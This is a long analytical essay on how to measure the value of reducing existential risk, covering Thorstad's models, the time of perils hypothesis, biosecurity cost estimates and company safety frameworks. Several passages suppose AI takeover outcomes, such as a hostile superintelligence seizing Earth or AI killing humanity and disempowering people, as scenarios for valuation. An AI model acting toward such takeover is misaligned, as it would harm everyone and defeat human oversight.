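OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Path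 to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework in September to classify its new model's hacking abilities.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the capability levels at which a model needs additional safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticised the framework for relying on the company's internal judgment with limited external accountability. That criticism matters for any framework in which the company chooses the baseline, because the choice can greatly change the score.

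Suppose a company's models carry a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and its rivals' models carry a 30% risk. The company is considering safeguards that would eliminate its 2%. This example leaves out other sources of risk, and *F* is still 10%.

| Score | Company's models alone | All developers, independent risks | All developers, attackers switch models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points removed | 2 | 1.4 | 0 |
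| Share of risk removed | 100% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Survival gain | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Fraction of future value | 0.2 points | 0.14 points | 0 points |

Whether rivals' risk excuses a company from adding safeguards depends on how the risks are related. The risks of each company losing control of its own AI could be close to independent, in which case the safeguards still remove 1.4 points. But terrorists who want to use a model to build a weapon may switch to a rival's, in which case the safeguards achieve nothing unless the rivals adopt them too. Marginal risk analysis is therefore more persuasive for misuse than for loss of control, although attackers may find a rival's model less useful.

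The choice of score also affects what counts as a "meaningful" increase in risk. If the company in the example relaxes its safeguards and the risk from its models rises from 2% to 3%, that is a proportional increase of 50%. Total risk from all developers rises from 31.4% to 32.1%, a proportional increase of only 2.2%. The more dangerous the company's rivals are, the smaller the proportional increase in total risk is. Measured in percentage points, the increase shrinks much less, from 1 to 0.7. The chance of survival falls by about 1% in proportional terms, whether or not the rivals' risk is included.

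Comparing each new model with those already on sale can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If ten releases each add half a percentage point, each looks minor, but together they add 5 points. A fixed baseline avoids this. When OpenAI assesses whether a model could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, it compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. So a model can count as dangerous under either company's framework even if a rival has already released one just as capable.

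## Risk in later centuries

The value of getting through this century depends on how long people can expect to last afterwards. Suppose that every century carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe. That is the period risk. The cumulative risk, or the chance of at least one catastrophe in *N* centuries, is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>

which comes to 89% for ten centuries. A project that lowers this century's risk from 20% to 19% lowers the ten-century risk by only 0.13 percentage points, because people who get through this century have only a 13% chance of getting through the next nine. If the risk instead fell to 0.01% per century after this one, the same project would lower the ten-century risk by almost a full point.

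The survival gain is 1.25% in both cases, whether you count one century or ten. But a 1.25% gain in the future's value does much less good when that future is short than when it is long.

### The same risk in every century

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, started from a model by Toby Ord, who published a version of it in an appendix to *The Precipice*. As in the model that Practical Ethics described, every century carries the same risk, *r*, and is worth *v* if people get through it. Nothing has any value after a catastrophe, so the expected value of the future is

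*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a 20% risk, the future is worth four centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Surviving this century gives people its value, *v*, plus a future just like the one we face now, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. A project that makes an absolute cut of *f* in this century's risk raises the chance of getting this total by *f*, so it is worth *fv*/*r*. A relative cut of *f* lowers the risk by only *f* × *r*, so it is worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*.

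| Risk per century | Value of surviving this one | Value of removing one point | Value of halving this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5*v* | 0.05*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 2% | 50*v* | 0.5*v* | 0.5*v* |

*Summary*, Harris's short account of the paper, explains why halving a high risk does as much good as halving a low one. Halving a high risk removes more percentage points, but the future it protects is probably shorter. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so a funder can score projects by the share of total risk they remove without knowing the total.

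In this model, a higher estimate of existential risk does not change the value of a proportional reduction and lowers the value of a one-percentage-point reduction, even though people usually take a high estimate as a reason to spend more on reducing the risk. Thorstad acknowledged that risk might be easier to reduce when it is high, which would strengthen the case for spending more.

The model also limits how much good anyone can do this century. Eliminating the whole of this century's risk is worth one *v*, and removing a trillionth of it is worth a trillionth of *v*. Thorstad thought that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good than that. Even lasting reductions achieve less than one might expect. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century is worth

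[*f* / (1 − *f*)] × *v*/*r*

so if the risk is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people could live in them and have better lives. Thorstad let the value of the *N*th century grow in proportion to *N*, *N*<sup>2</sup> or *N*<sup>3</sup>. Cubic growth roughly fits a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. The table shows what a 10% relative cut in this century's risk is worth.

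| Growth in value | 20% risk | 2% risk | 0.2% risk | 0.02% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* | 500*v* |
| Quadratic | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* | 5 million *v* |
| Cubic | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* | 75 billion *v* |

If value grows from one century to the next, neither a percentage point of risk reduction nor a proportional cut has a fixed value. Under linear growth, a 10% proportional cut is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%, and a one-point cut is worth a hundred times as much. The value of a proportional cut still varies less, but anyone who uses this measure has to state the level of risk.

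### One dangerous century

The ranking changes if the danger is temporary. The time of perils hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the present period.

Suppose the risk falls to 0.01% in every century after this one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000*v*, made up of *v* for this century and 9,999*v* for the future. One percentage point of this century's risk is therefore worth 100*v*, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. The value of a proportional reduction here depends on the starting risk. A 10% relative cut removes 2 points from a 20% risk, which is worth 200*v*, but 0.2 points from a 2% risk, which is worth 20*v*.

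The danger might last longer than a century. If it lasts for *N* centuries, a relative cut of *f* in this century's risk is worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × *V*<sub>safe</sub>

where *V*<sub>safe</sub> is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which can never exceed *v*. The part after it multiplies the points removed by the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries and by the value of reaching safety. Thorstad calculated the value of a 10% relative cut when each dangerous century carries a 20% risk:

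| Dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 20 | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 3.0*v* |
| 50 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

(The text of the paper gives 160*v* for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but the table's 16*v* is correct.)

A long dangerous period lowers the value of reducing this century's risk most when the risk per century is high. Suppose the danger lasts for 20 centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% per century. If *v* is the value of one century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 1.5*v* when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century, but 68*v* when it is 2%. A 10% relative reduction in this century's risk is worth more at 20% than at 2% only if the danger lasts for 12 centuries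 or fewer.

Thorstad compared this to a person's risk of dying. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and can then expect a long and happy life, should spend a lot on surviving the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they should spend the money on enjoying the time they have.

### Bostrom's hundred million lives

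The difference between period risk and cumulative risk matters for Bostrom's claim that reducing risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. He gets 10<sup>16</sup> future lives by assuming that a billion people will be alive on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and that each will live for a century. A 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of saving them all is therefore worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives.

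Thorstad objected that the calculation works only for cumulative risk. It treats a reduction of 10<sup>−8</sup> as an extra 10<sup>−8</sup> chance that humanity lasts the full billion years, which is ten million centuries. For people to have even that small a chance of lasting so long, the risk per century must satisfy

(1 − *r*)<sup>10,000,000</sup> ≥ 10<sup>−8</sup>

and so cannot be above about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gave 1.6.) That is roughly 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20%. He also doubted that people today could do much about risk a million centuries from now.

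The alternative is to take the millionth of a point off this century's risk and ask what the survivors can expect. The answer depends on the risk in each later century:

| Risk in each later century | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 10 million |
| Zero | 100 million |

Bostrom's figure is correct if existential risk disappears after this century, but two million times too high if the risk stays at 20% per century. Knowing the reduction in percentage points is not enough to choose between these values.

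Keeping later risk very low would also require people who do not exist yet to cooperate. Thorstad gave the example of a generation that runs a one-in-ten risk when the goal is an average of one in a million. To make up for it, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk. Each generation would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, and none could punish its successors for being careless.

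### The price of biosecurity

Thorstad then applied the same correction to an estimate that people had used to argue for real spending. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would remove 1% of the risk of a biological existential catastrophe. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which puts 10<sup>16</sup> years of life at stake. The cost of saving a year of life is then

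$250 billion / (*N* × 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.01)

where *N* is the number of such catastrophes to expect per century. They estimated *N* in three ways.

This formula leaves out every other existential risk, now and later. Thorstad added a constant total risk of *r* per century. A programme that lowers biological risk, *b*, by 1% in every century then adds about 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01*b*/*r*<sup>2</sup> years of life, while one that lowers it only in this century adds 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.01*b*/*r*. The table shows the cost per year of life.

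| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | Permanent cut, total risk 20% | This century only, total risk 20% | This century only, total risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

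Two figures in the top row differ from Thorstad's tables, which mistakenly give $5 instead of $0.50 and $13 instead of $25. The $25 figure assumes a biological risk of 1%, because biological risk cannot exceed total risk.

Thorstad compared these costs with those of the best global health charities, which are about $100 per year of life. Most of the original estimates are below that figure, but none are if the total risk is 20% and the reduction in risk lasts only this century. If the estimates in the top row are right, a government that pays tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life should still fund the programme.

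These results depend on risk staying constant. If risk fell to 0.01% per century after this one, reducing it only in this century would cost about 1.6 times the original estimates, so most of Thorstad's correction would disappear. Another weakness of the original method, which Thorstad mentioned in a footnote, is that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk and the size of the future separately, although higher risk should mean a shorter expected future.

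Thorstad's last correction concerns how many people will live in later centuries. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 billion to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then save at most 300 million future lives in expectation, even if later risk were zero.

Future populations could be much larger if people settle other stars. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and reducing extinction risk is better than global health work if later risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changed one assumption, so that each colony grows for a thousand years before sending out settlers, and the threshold fell to about 0.15% per century.

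### Will the danger pass?

Much of the disagreement over measures is about whether later centuries will be safe. Thorstad examined three reasons to expect that they will be and found none convincing.

Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Thorstad asked how much this could reduce risk. A united world government would have 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and might take existential risk 20 times as seriously. But reducing risk from 20% to 0.01% requires a 2,000-fold reduction.

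The second reason for the hypothesis comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Thorstad thought this was among the best arguments for the hypothesis. But the model assumes that consumption causes the risk, while most people who expect a catastrophe worry about new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to send one towards it. Countries may also spend less on safety than they should, because most of the benefit goes to other countries.

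Settling other planets, the third reason, would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord put all natural risks this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all risks combined. Thorstad doubted that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligent AI that had taken over the Earth. In the comments on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, his forum version of the argument, one reader replied that it would be hard for a pandemic to reach colonists who had airlocks and had seen people dying on Earth. Thorstad answered that attackers might first spread a dormant virus to everyone and activate it later.

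In reply to *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed to a comment by Carl Shulman. Shulman expected risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and gave seven reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection and sterilisation would stop biological attacks. Countries outside a nuclear war could survive the resulting nuclear winter, and local production would make economies easier to rebuild. Space colonies would survive a disaster on Earth. The other two reasons, listed in the forum encyclopedia entry *Time of perils*, are that well-aligned AI could block misaligned AI and that AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

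Thorstad asked whether each reason could produce a 2,000-fold fall in risk by itself. The seven reasons on Shulman's list don't each have to do that, because each deals with a different danger, but together they have to cover every danger, including any that people have not yet thought of.

Other readers thought constant risk was a strange starting assumption. Estimates such as Ord's one in six apply only to this century, and Ord did not expect the same risk in every later one. He put the risk over humanity's whole future at about one in two. If humanity avoided catastrophe this century, it would then have a 60% chance of avoiding it in all later ones, so removing one percentage point of this century's risk would remove 0.6 points of cumulative risk.

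Survival is also evidence that the risk was low. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 1% in every century, so the expected risk for the first century is 10.5%. If people are still around after ten centuries, 1% is much more likely to be right, and the expected risk for the eleventh century is about 3%. The expected risk falls over time even though the actual risk stays the same.

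### If AI ends the danger

One argument is that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. Thorstad set this argument aside in a footnote because he thought it too difficult to settle in a paper. One forum reader argued that AI is a one-off danger in any case, because if the first superhuman AI does not destroy humanity, any later hostile AI will face an opponent that is at least as intelligent and had a head start.

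If AI could lower risk in later centuries, what replaces an AI catastrophe would matter far more than it does when only one century is counted. Suppose that well-controlled AI would lower later risk to 0.01% per century, while risk in a world without powerful AI would stay at 20%. Replacing one percentage point of AI catastrophe with well-controlled AI is then worth 100*v*, but replacing it with a world that never builds powerful AI is worth only 0.05*v*. Both count as one percentage point of risk reduction. This comparison undervalues a project that only delays AI, since people might still build it safely later.

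The argument for reducing existential risk also requires more assumptions if it depends on risk staying low in later centuries. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gave advanced AI as the main reason to think that risk could fall to almost nothing for billions of years. A commenter, mhendric, observed that the original argument depended only on a dangerous technology and a large future, while the new one also depends on that technology, in good hands, removing every other danger. Anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible will reject the new argument.

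### A modest chance of safety

A funder doesn't need to be confident that later centuries will be safe. Let *p* be the probability that risk falls to 0.01% after this century, and suppose that otherwise it stays at *r* forever. The expected value of surviving this century is

*p* × 10,000*v* + (1 − *p*) × *v*/*r*

| Chance that risk falls | One point, *r* = 20% | One point, *r* = 2% | 10% relative cut, *r* = 20% | 10% relative cut, *r* = 2% |
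|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05*v* | 0.5*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 0.15*v* | 0.6*v* | 0.3*v* | 0.12*v* |
| 1% | 1.05*v* | 1.5*v* | 2.1*v* | 0.3*v* |
| 10% | 10*v* | 10.5*v* | 20*v* | 2.1*v* |
| 100% | 100*v* | 100*v* | 200*v* | 20*v* |

If the time of perils hypothesis has even a 1% chance of being true, cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point is 21 times as valuable as it would be if the danger were certain to last. That chance also brings the values of a one-point cut at the two starting risks much closer together. At a 10% chance, they differ by only about 4%, while a 10% relative cut is worth almost ten times as much at the higher risk as at the lower one. So someone who gives the hypothesis even modest credence has good reason to measure prevention in percentage points.

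Averaging the risks first would hide this. With a 1% chance of safety, the average later risk is 19.8%, which would make surviving this century worth about 5*v* instead of the correct 105*v*. Shulman made the same point by citing the economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that the lowest plausible discount rate dominates over long periods because worlds with higher rates soon stop contributing anything.

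Bentham's Bulldog used a similar argument against Thorstad. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible at all, and a 10% chance that people who avoid one catastrophe will survive long enough to reach it. Preventing a catastrophe is then worth a hundredth of what it would be if near-zero risk were certain to follow. If the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> people, dividing its value by a hundred makes little difference. Bentham's Bulldog added that a civilisation that lasted only 10,000 years might still create enormous value with digital minds.

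It is harder to say how likely the hypothesis is. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, suggests a 5% to 10% chance that something ensures long-term survival, but describes this as a subjective judgment. A forum reader argued that humanity has lasted long enough to show that risk used to be low, so if it is high now, a return to low risk is no more surprising than a permanent rise. Others replied that risk might instead go up and down repeatedly, or jump rarely and then stay at the new level. The reader conceded that such possibilities might justify odds of between 10 to 1 and 1,000 to 1 against the hypothesis, but nowhere near 100,000 to 1.

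Thorstad answered this kind of argument in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). The version of the hypothesis that produces enormous values combines several strong claims: risk is 10% to 20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and stays low without exception for perhaps a million years or longer. He saw no reason to assume that the probability of all this was near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. One could make countless claims about the far future, and most must be very unlikely because most contradict each other. His example was a "time of carols" in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever.

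In the example above, a safe future contributes more than a dangerous one only if its probability is above about 0.05%. A probability of 1% is well above that threshold, but 0.001% is well below it. If later risk could fall to one in a million per century, the threshold would be about 0.0005%, and a probability of 0.001% would be enough.

Thorstad also warned against using the same reply repeatedly. Supporters might lower their estimates by a factor of 100 for doubts about later risk, then lower them further for doubts about population and about whether tiny chances of huge benefits should guide decisions at all. Their argument may still hold after any one of these reductions, but he doubted that it would hold after all of them.

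The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had quoted, responded in the comments that people can reasonably disagree about which claims start out implausible. He found Shulman's case for lasting safety reasonable, and thought Thorstad was the one making extreme claims by giving lasting safety almost no weight. In his view, neither side could treat its starting probabilities as the default and demand that the other do all the arguing.

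Thorstad is right that we should not assign a claim a 1% probability just because it would matter if true. But the time of perils hypothesis has much more support than the time of carols, since people can describe technologies that would remove particular dangers. A probability below 0.05% would require great confidence that none of these technologies will work well enough.

These averages can also mislead when this century's risk is linked to the risk in later ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that civilisation is robust, with no risk this century and 0.01% in each later one, and a 90% chance that it is fragile, with a 20% risk in every century. The average risk this century is 18%, and surviving it is worth about 1,000*v* on average. Halving the risk removes 9 percentage points, all from the fragile case, where surviving is worth only 5*v*, so the reduction is worth 0.45*v*. Multiplying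 the 9 points by the average value of surviving would wrongly give 90*v*. This error does not arise in the table, where this century is assumed to be equally dangerous whether or not later ones are safe.

### How long a reduction lasts

Real projects rarely lower risk for exactly a century. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, extends the models to risks that vary from year to year and to reductions of different durations. In one example, the world lasts at most 10,000 years, and risk is about 0.22% a year for a century (20% in total) and 0.01% a year after that. Halving the risk for five years is then worth 28.6 years of a world like ours.

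That project achieves a 50% relative reduction in risk, but only for five years. Over the century, it lowers the risk from 20% to about 19.55%, a relative reduction of 2.2%. A proportional reduction therefore needs a stated period, just as a reduction in percentage points does.

Muñoz Morán compared four patterns of risk and five patterns of growth in value. The next table gives some of the results, in years of present-day value, for a small five-year reduction in risk.

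| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 |
| One dangerous period, then low | 0.0089 | 54,600 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 44,100 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.56 |

A second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so the time of perils does not have to be the last one for survival to be worth a great deal. Growth matters far more. With one dangerous period, cubic growth multiplies the value about 6 million times. (The report's summary says 11 million, which does not match its own table.)

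The report calls the reduction in this comparison "one basis point", but it is a relative cut of 0.01%. An absolute cut of 0.01 percentage points would be about 450 times as large at the annual risk in the earlier example. Zhang's prices are for absolute basis points, so combining them with these results would be a serious mistake.

Making a risk reduction last longer has diminishing returns. With one dangerous period and constant value, a reduction that lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts five, but extending it from 50 years to 500 only multiplies its value by 2.3. Muñoz Morán suspected that few effects would last beyond 50 years, since political and technological changes could undo them and someone else might eventually have done the same work.

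Vasco Grilo raised a more basic doubt in the discussion that Mathers started, arguing that the easiest way to lower the risk of extinction in 2025 is to postpone it until 2026. The time-of-perils calculation instead assumes that people who avoid a catastrophe this century then face the same later risks as other survivors. If a project only postpones a catastrophe, the percentage-point reduction in this century's risk will overstate what the project achieves, even if the time of perils hypothesis is true.

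One way to avoid these questions is to ignore the far future. In a 2023 analysis, Rethink Priorities counted only the benefits to people over the next 120 to 180 years, assuming population and quality of life close to today's. It estimated that a project that reduced risk by 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, or one basis point per $670 million or so, would be about ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. That price is within the range that Zhang had proposed for his fund.

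## Catastrophes that do not end in extinction

In the models of later centuries, nothing has any value after a catastrophe. That is true of extinction, but people could survive a nuclear war, a dictatorship or an AI takeover and still have a future worth something. A funder who scores projects in percentage points or proportions has to decide which of these disasters count as catastrophes, and then treat all of those as equally bad. Scoring by the fraction of the future's value instead requires the funder to estimate how much value each disaster would destroy.

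### Where to draw the line

The narrowest definition of catastrophe counts only human extinction. Greaves found two faults with this before turning to disasters that people survive. Humanity will eventually die out anyway, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. And nothing of value is necessarily lost if humans evolve into another species or if other intelligent, sentient beings replace them. Her revised definition counts the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

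Even this definition involves value judgments. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether and how we should prevent extinction often depends on what we mean by "humanity", which in turn depends on what we value about humans. Two funders who count only extinction could therefore disagree about whether a takeover by sentient AI qualifies.

Counting only extinction also leaves out disasters that may be nearly as bad. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic whose few survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, a permanent totalitarian regime, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

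Bostrom's definition includes these catastrophes because it also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of potential. It doesn't specify how large a loss is drastic, and Greaves thought "potential" was unclear too. In the earlier case, a dictatorship takes over the world and people have a slight chance of escaping it. The takeover hardly reduces potential if the word means the best future that is still possible. It also falls outside the definition if potential means what humanity could expect by acting as well as possible, because the takeover is a disaster only if people don't act that well. Greaves concluded that the most sensible meaning of "potential" is expected value.

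Greaves's preferred definition is close to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, but requires the loss of expected value to be permanent. This excludes an imaginary case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, with no lasting effects after 2200. Greaves accepted this exclusion because nobody expects a real catastrophe to take this form. A full calculation of expected value would still include the victims' suffering, but *S* × *F* would leave out any suffering before 2100.

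Two other definitions set a numerical threshold. When Zhang asked what a basis point was worth, he counted any catastrophe that would permanently leave Earth-originating life with less than half of the value it could otherwise have achieved. Forethought's paper by MacAskill and Trammell instead counts outcomes within 0.001 of zero. They did not set the threshold at exactly zero because even a takeover by misaligned AI would probably leave a little value. With a threshold of zero, preventing such a takeover would count as improving *F*, as would almost everything else that longtermists now do.

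The table applies these lines to five permanent outcomes with invented values. It assumes that the future would otherwise be worth 0.1 on average and includes both fractions that Greaves thought reasonable.

| Permanent outcome | Value | Extinction only | Within 0.001 of zero | 90% of expected value lost | Half of expected value lost | Half of achievable value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
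| No intelligent life | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harsh world dictatorship | 0.0005 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subsistence farming | 0.005 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small, poor civilisation | 0.04 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Good but limited civilisation | 0.4 | No | No | No | No | Yes |

If each outcome had a 1% chance, existential risk would range from 1% to 5%, depending on the definition. Two forecasters who agree on the probability of every outcome could therefore report very different risks. The oddest case is the last row, where a future permanently limited to 0.4 is four times as good as what people could otherwise expect, but is still a catastrophe under Zhang's wording because it rules out anything better.

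*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes a broader complaint about such definitions, arguing that some assumptions began as rules of thumb, became fixed in the vocabulary, and now steer people away from calculating expected value.

### Two projects

Suppose project A cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, and project B cuts the risk of a collapse of civilisation from 10% to 5%. The risks are independent, and if humanity survives, a collapse reduces the future's value by a tenth on average.

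| Score | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Points removed, counting extinction only | 1 | 0 |
| Points removed, counting both disasters | 1 | 5 |
| Share of the targeted risk removed | 50% | 50% |
| Expected value gained | about 1 point | about 0.5 points |

In the last row, a future with neither disaster is worth 100 points. Before either project, the expected value is 100 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 97.02 points. Project A raises it to 98.01 and project B to 97.51. If a future with neither disaster is worth a tenth of the best feasible future, both gains are a tenth as large when measured as fractions of the best feasible future's value.

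Depending on the score, project B is worthless, half as good as project A, equally good, or five times as good. Counting only extinction treats the collapse as harmless, while counting both disasters equally treats it as being as bad as extinction.

If *c* is the share of the future's value that a collapse destroys, the gains are

A: 0.01 × (1 − 0.1*c*)

B: 0.98 × 0.05 × *c*

A and B do equal good when *c* is a fifth. If a collapse destroys only 1% of the future's value, A does about 20 times as much good as B, and if it destroys half, B does about 2.6 times as much good as A. A funder choosing between the two only needs to judge whether the loss is above or below a fifth, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

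An average loss of a tenth could also arise in different ways. If one collapse in ten permanently destroys all of the future's value and the other nine do no lasting harm, Project B removes about half a percentage point of existential risk, and percentage points agree with expected value. But if every collapse destroys exactly a tenth of that value, none of them is existential, and B scores zero although it does just as much good. A measure of existential risk can therefore include disasters that people might not recover from, as long as forecasters estimate the chance of recovery, but it omits moderate losses even when they are likely.

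### What an AI takeover would leave

The same problem affects estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that asked people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from 50% to 70%. They had chosen to attend, so their answers do not represent public opinion. A funder who counts only extinction could not use the 70% figure, because it combines extinction with severe disempowerment.

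For each outcome, the next table shows what a project would achieve by shifting one percentage point of probability from that outcome to an ordinary future worth 0.1. The outcome values are again invented.

| Outcome | Value | Human extinction prevented | Gain in *S* | Fraction of future value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and creates nothing of value | 0 | 1 point | 1 point | 0.1 points |
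| AI kills everyone but creates some happy minds | 0.02 | 1 point | 0 | 0.08 points |
| Humans live well on Earth, AI wastes everything else | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 point | 0.1 points |
| A few people seize power permanently | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 points |
| AI or its owners cause lasting, widespread suffering | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 points |

A future run by AI could be valuable even if the AI is not sentient. Greaves pointed out that such an AI might wipe out humanity and then create large numbers of other beings with good lives. The takeover then need not be an existential catastrophe from an impartial point of view. The table's figure of 0.08 points leaves out the deaths of everyone alive at the time, which most people would also want to count.

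MacAskill and Trammell's line splits these partly valuable takeovers into two groups. If an AI's future would be worth 0.0009, reducing the risk of its takeover by one percentage point raises *S* by one point. If that future would be worth 0.0011, the same reduction raises *F* instead. The gain in future value is about 0.099 points in both cases. Nobody can forecast the value of an AI's future that precisely, so it may be impossible to say whether a given piece of AI safety research is work on survival or on flourishing. The product *S* × *F* accounts for the benefit either way, but *S* alone does not.

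If humans live comfortably on Earth but hold no power, the severity of the outcome depends mostly on whether value has an upper limit, as it did for the common-sense utopia. People could therefore agree on how likely this outcome is but disagree about whether preventing it is one of the most important things anyone could do.

A seizure of power by a few people could destroy half of the future's value and still be far from MacAskill and Trammell's line. They thought that very few people were working on the risk of AI-enabled military coups, and that this work might be the most effective way to reduce the risk of autocracy. The work could still score zero if it were measured only by *S*.

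The distinction also matters when a project replaces one bad outcome with another. Suppose strict controls on AI lower the probability of a takeover that leaves the future worthless by one percentage point, but in those cases whoever holds the controls gains permanent power. *S* rises by one point. If the rulers' future is worth 0.05, the gain in future value is 0.05 points, half of what the rise in *S* implies. If they cause enough suffering to make the future worth −0.1, the project does harm.

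Outcomes worse than extinction are a problem for any definition with only one threshold. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* treats the three kinds of catastrophe as overlapping categories, and Zhang explicitly included the worst futures full of suffering in existential risk. Under his definition, preventing one percentage point of risk of the last outcome in the table scores the same as preventing one point of extinction risk, although it does twice as much good. *S* is even worse here because a future worth −0.1 is not close to zero and so counts as survival.

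### Food without sunlight

Some projects make a catastrophe less damaging without making it less likely. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compares one such project, resilient foods, with AI safety. Smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block the sun for 5 to 10 years. Resilient foods need little or no sunlight. They include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

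Research on these foods does not prevent nuclear war, so its benefit cannot be measured in percentage points of war risk. It might even increase that risk, because leaders who know about a backup food supply may keep larger arsenals. To measure the benefit, Denkenberger and colleagues had to estimate how much of humanity's long-term potential a nuclear war would destroy and how much of that loss the foods would avert.

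The model has two versions. One used a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, along with Denkenberger's own estimates, and the other used estimates by his co-author Anders Sandberg. Both also covered smaller disasters that cut global food production by about 10%, such as extreme weather on several continents. The table gives the average inputs and their product, which is the expected loss per year.

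| Average estimate | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of full-scale nuclear war per year | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
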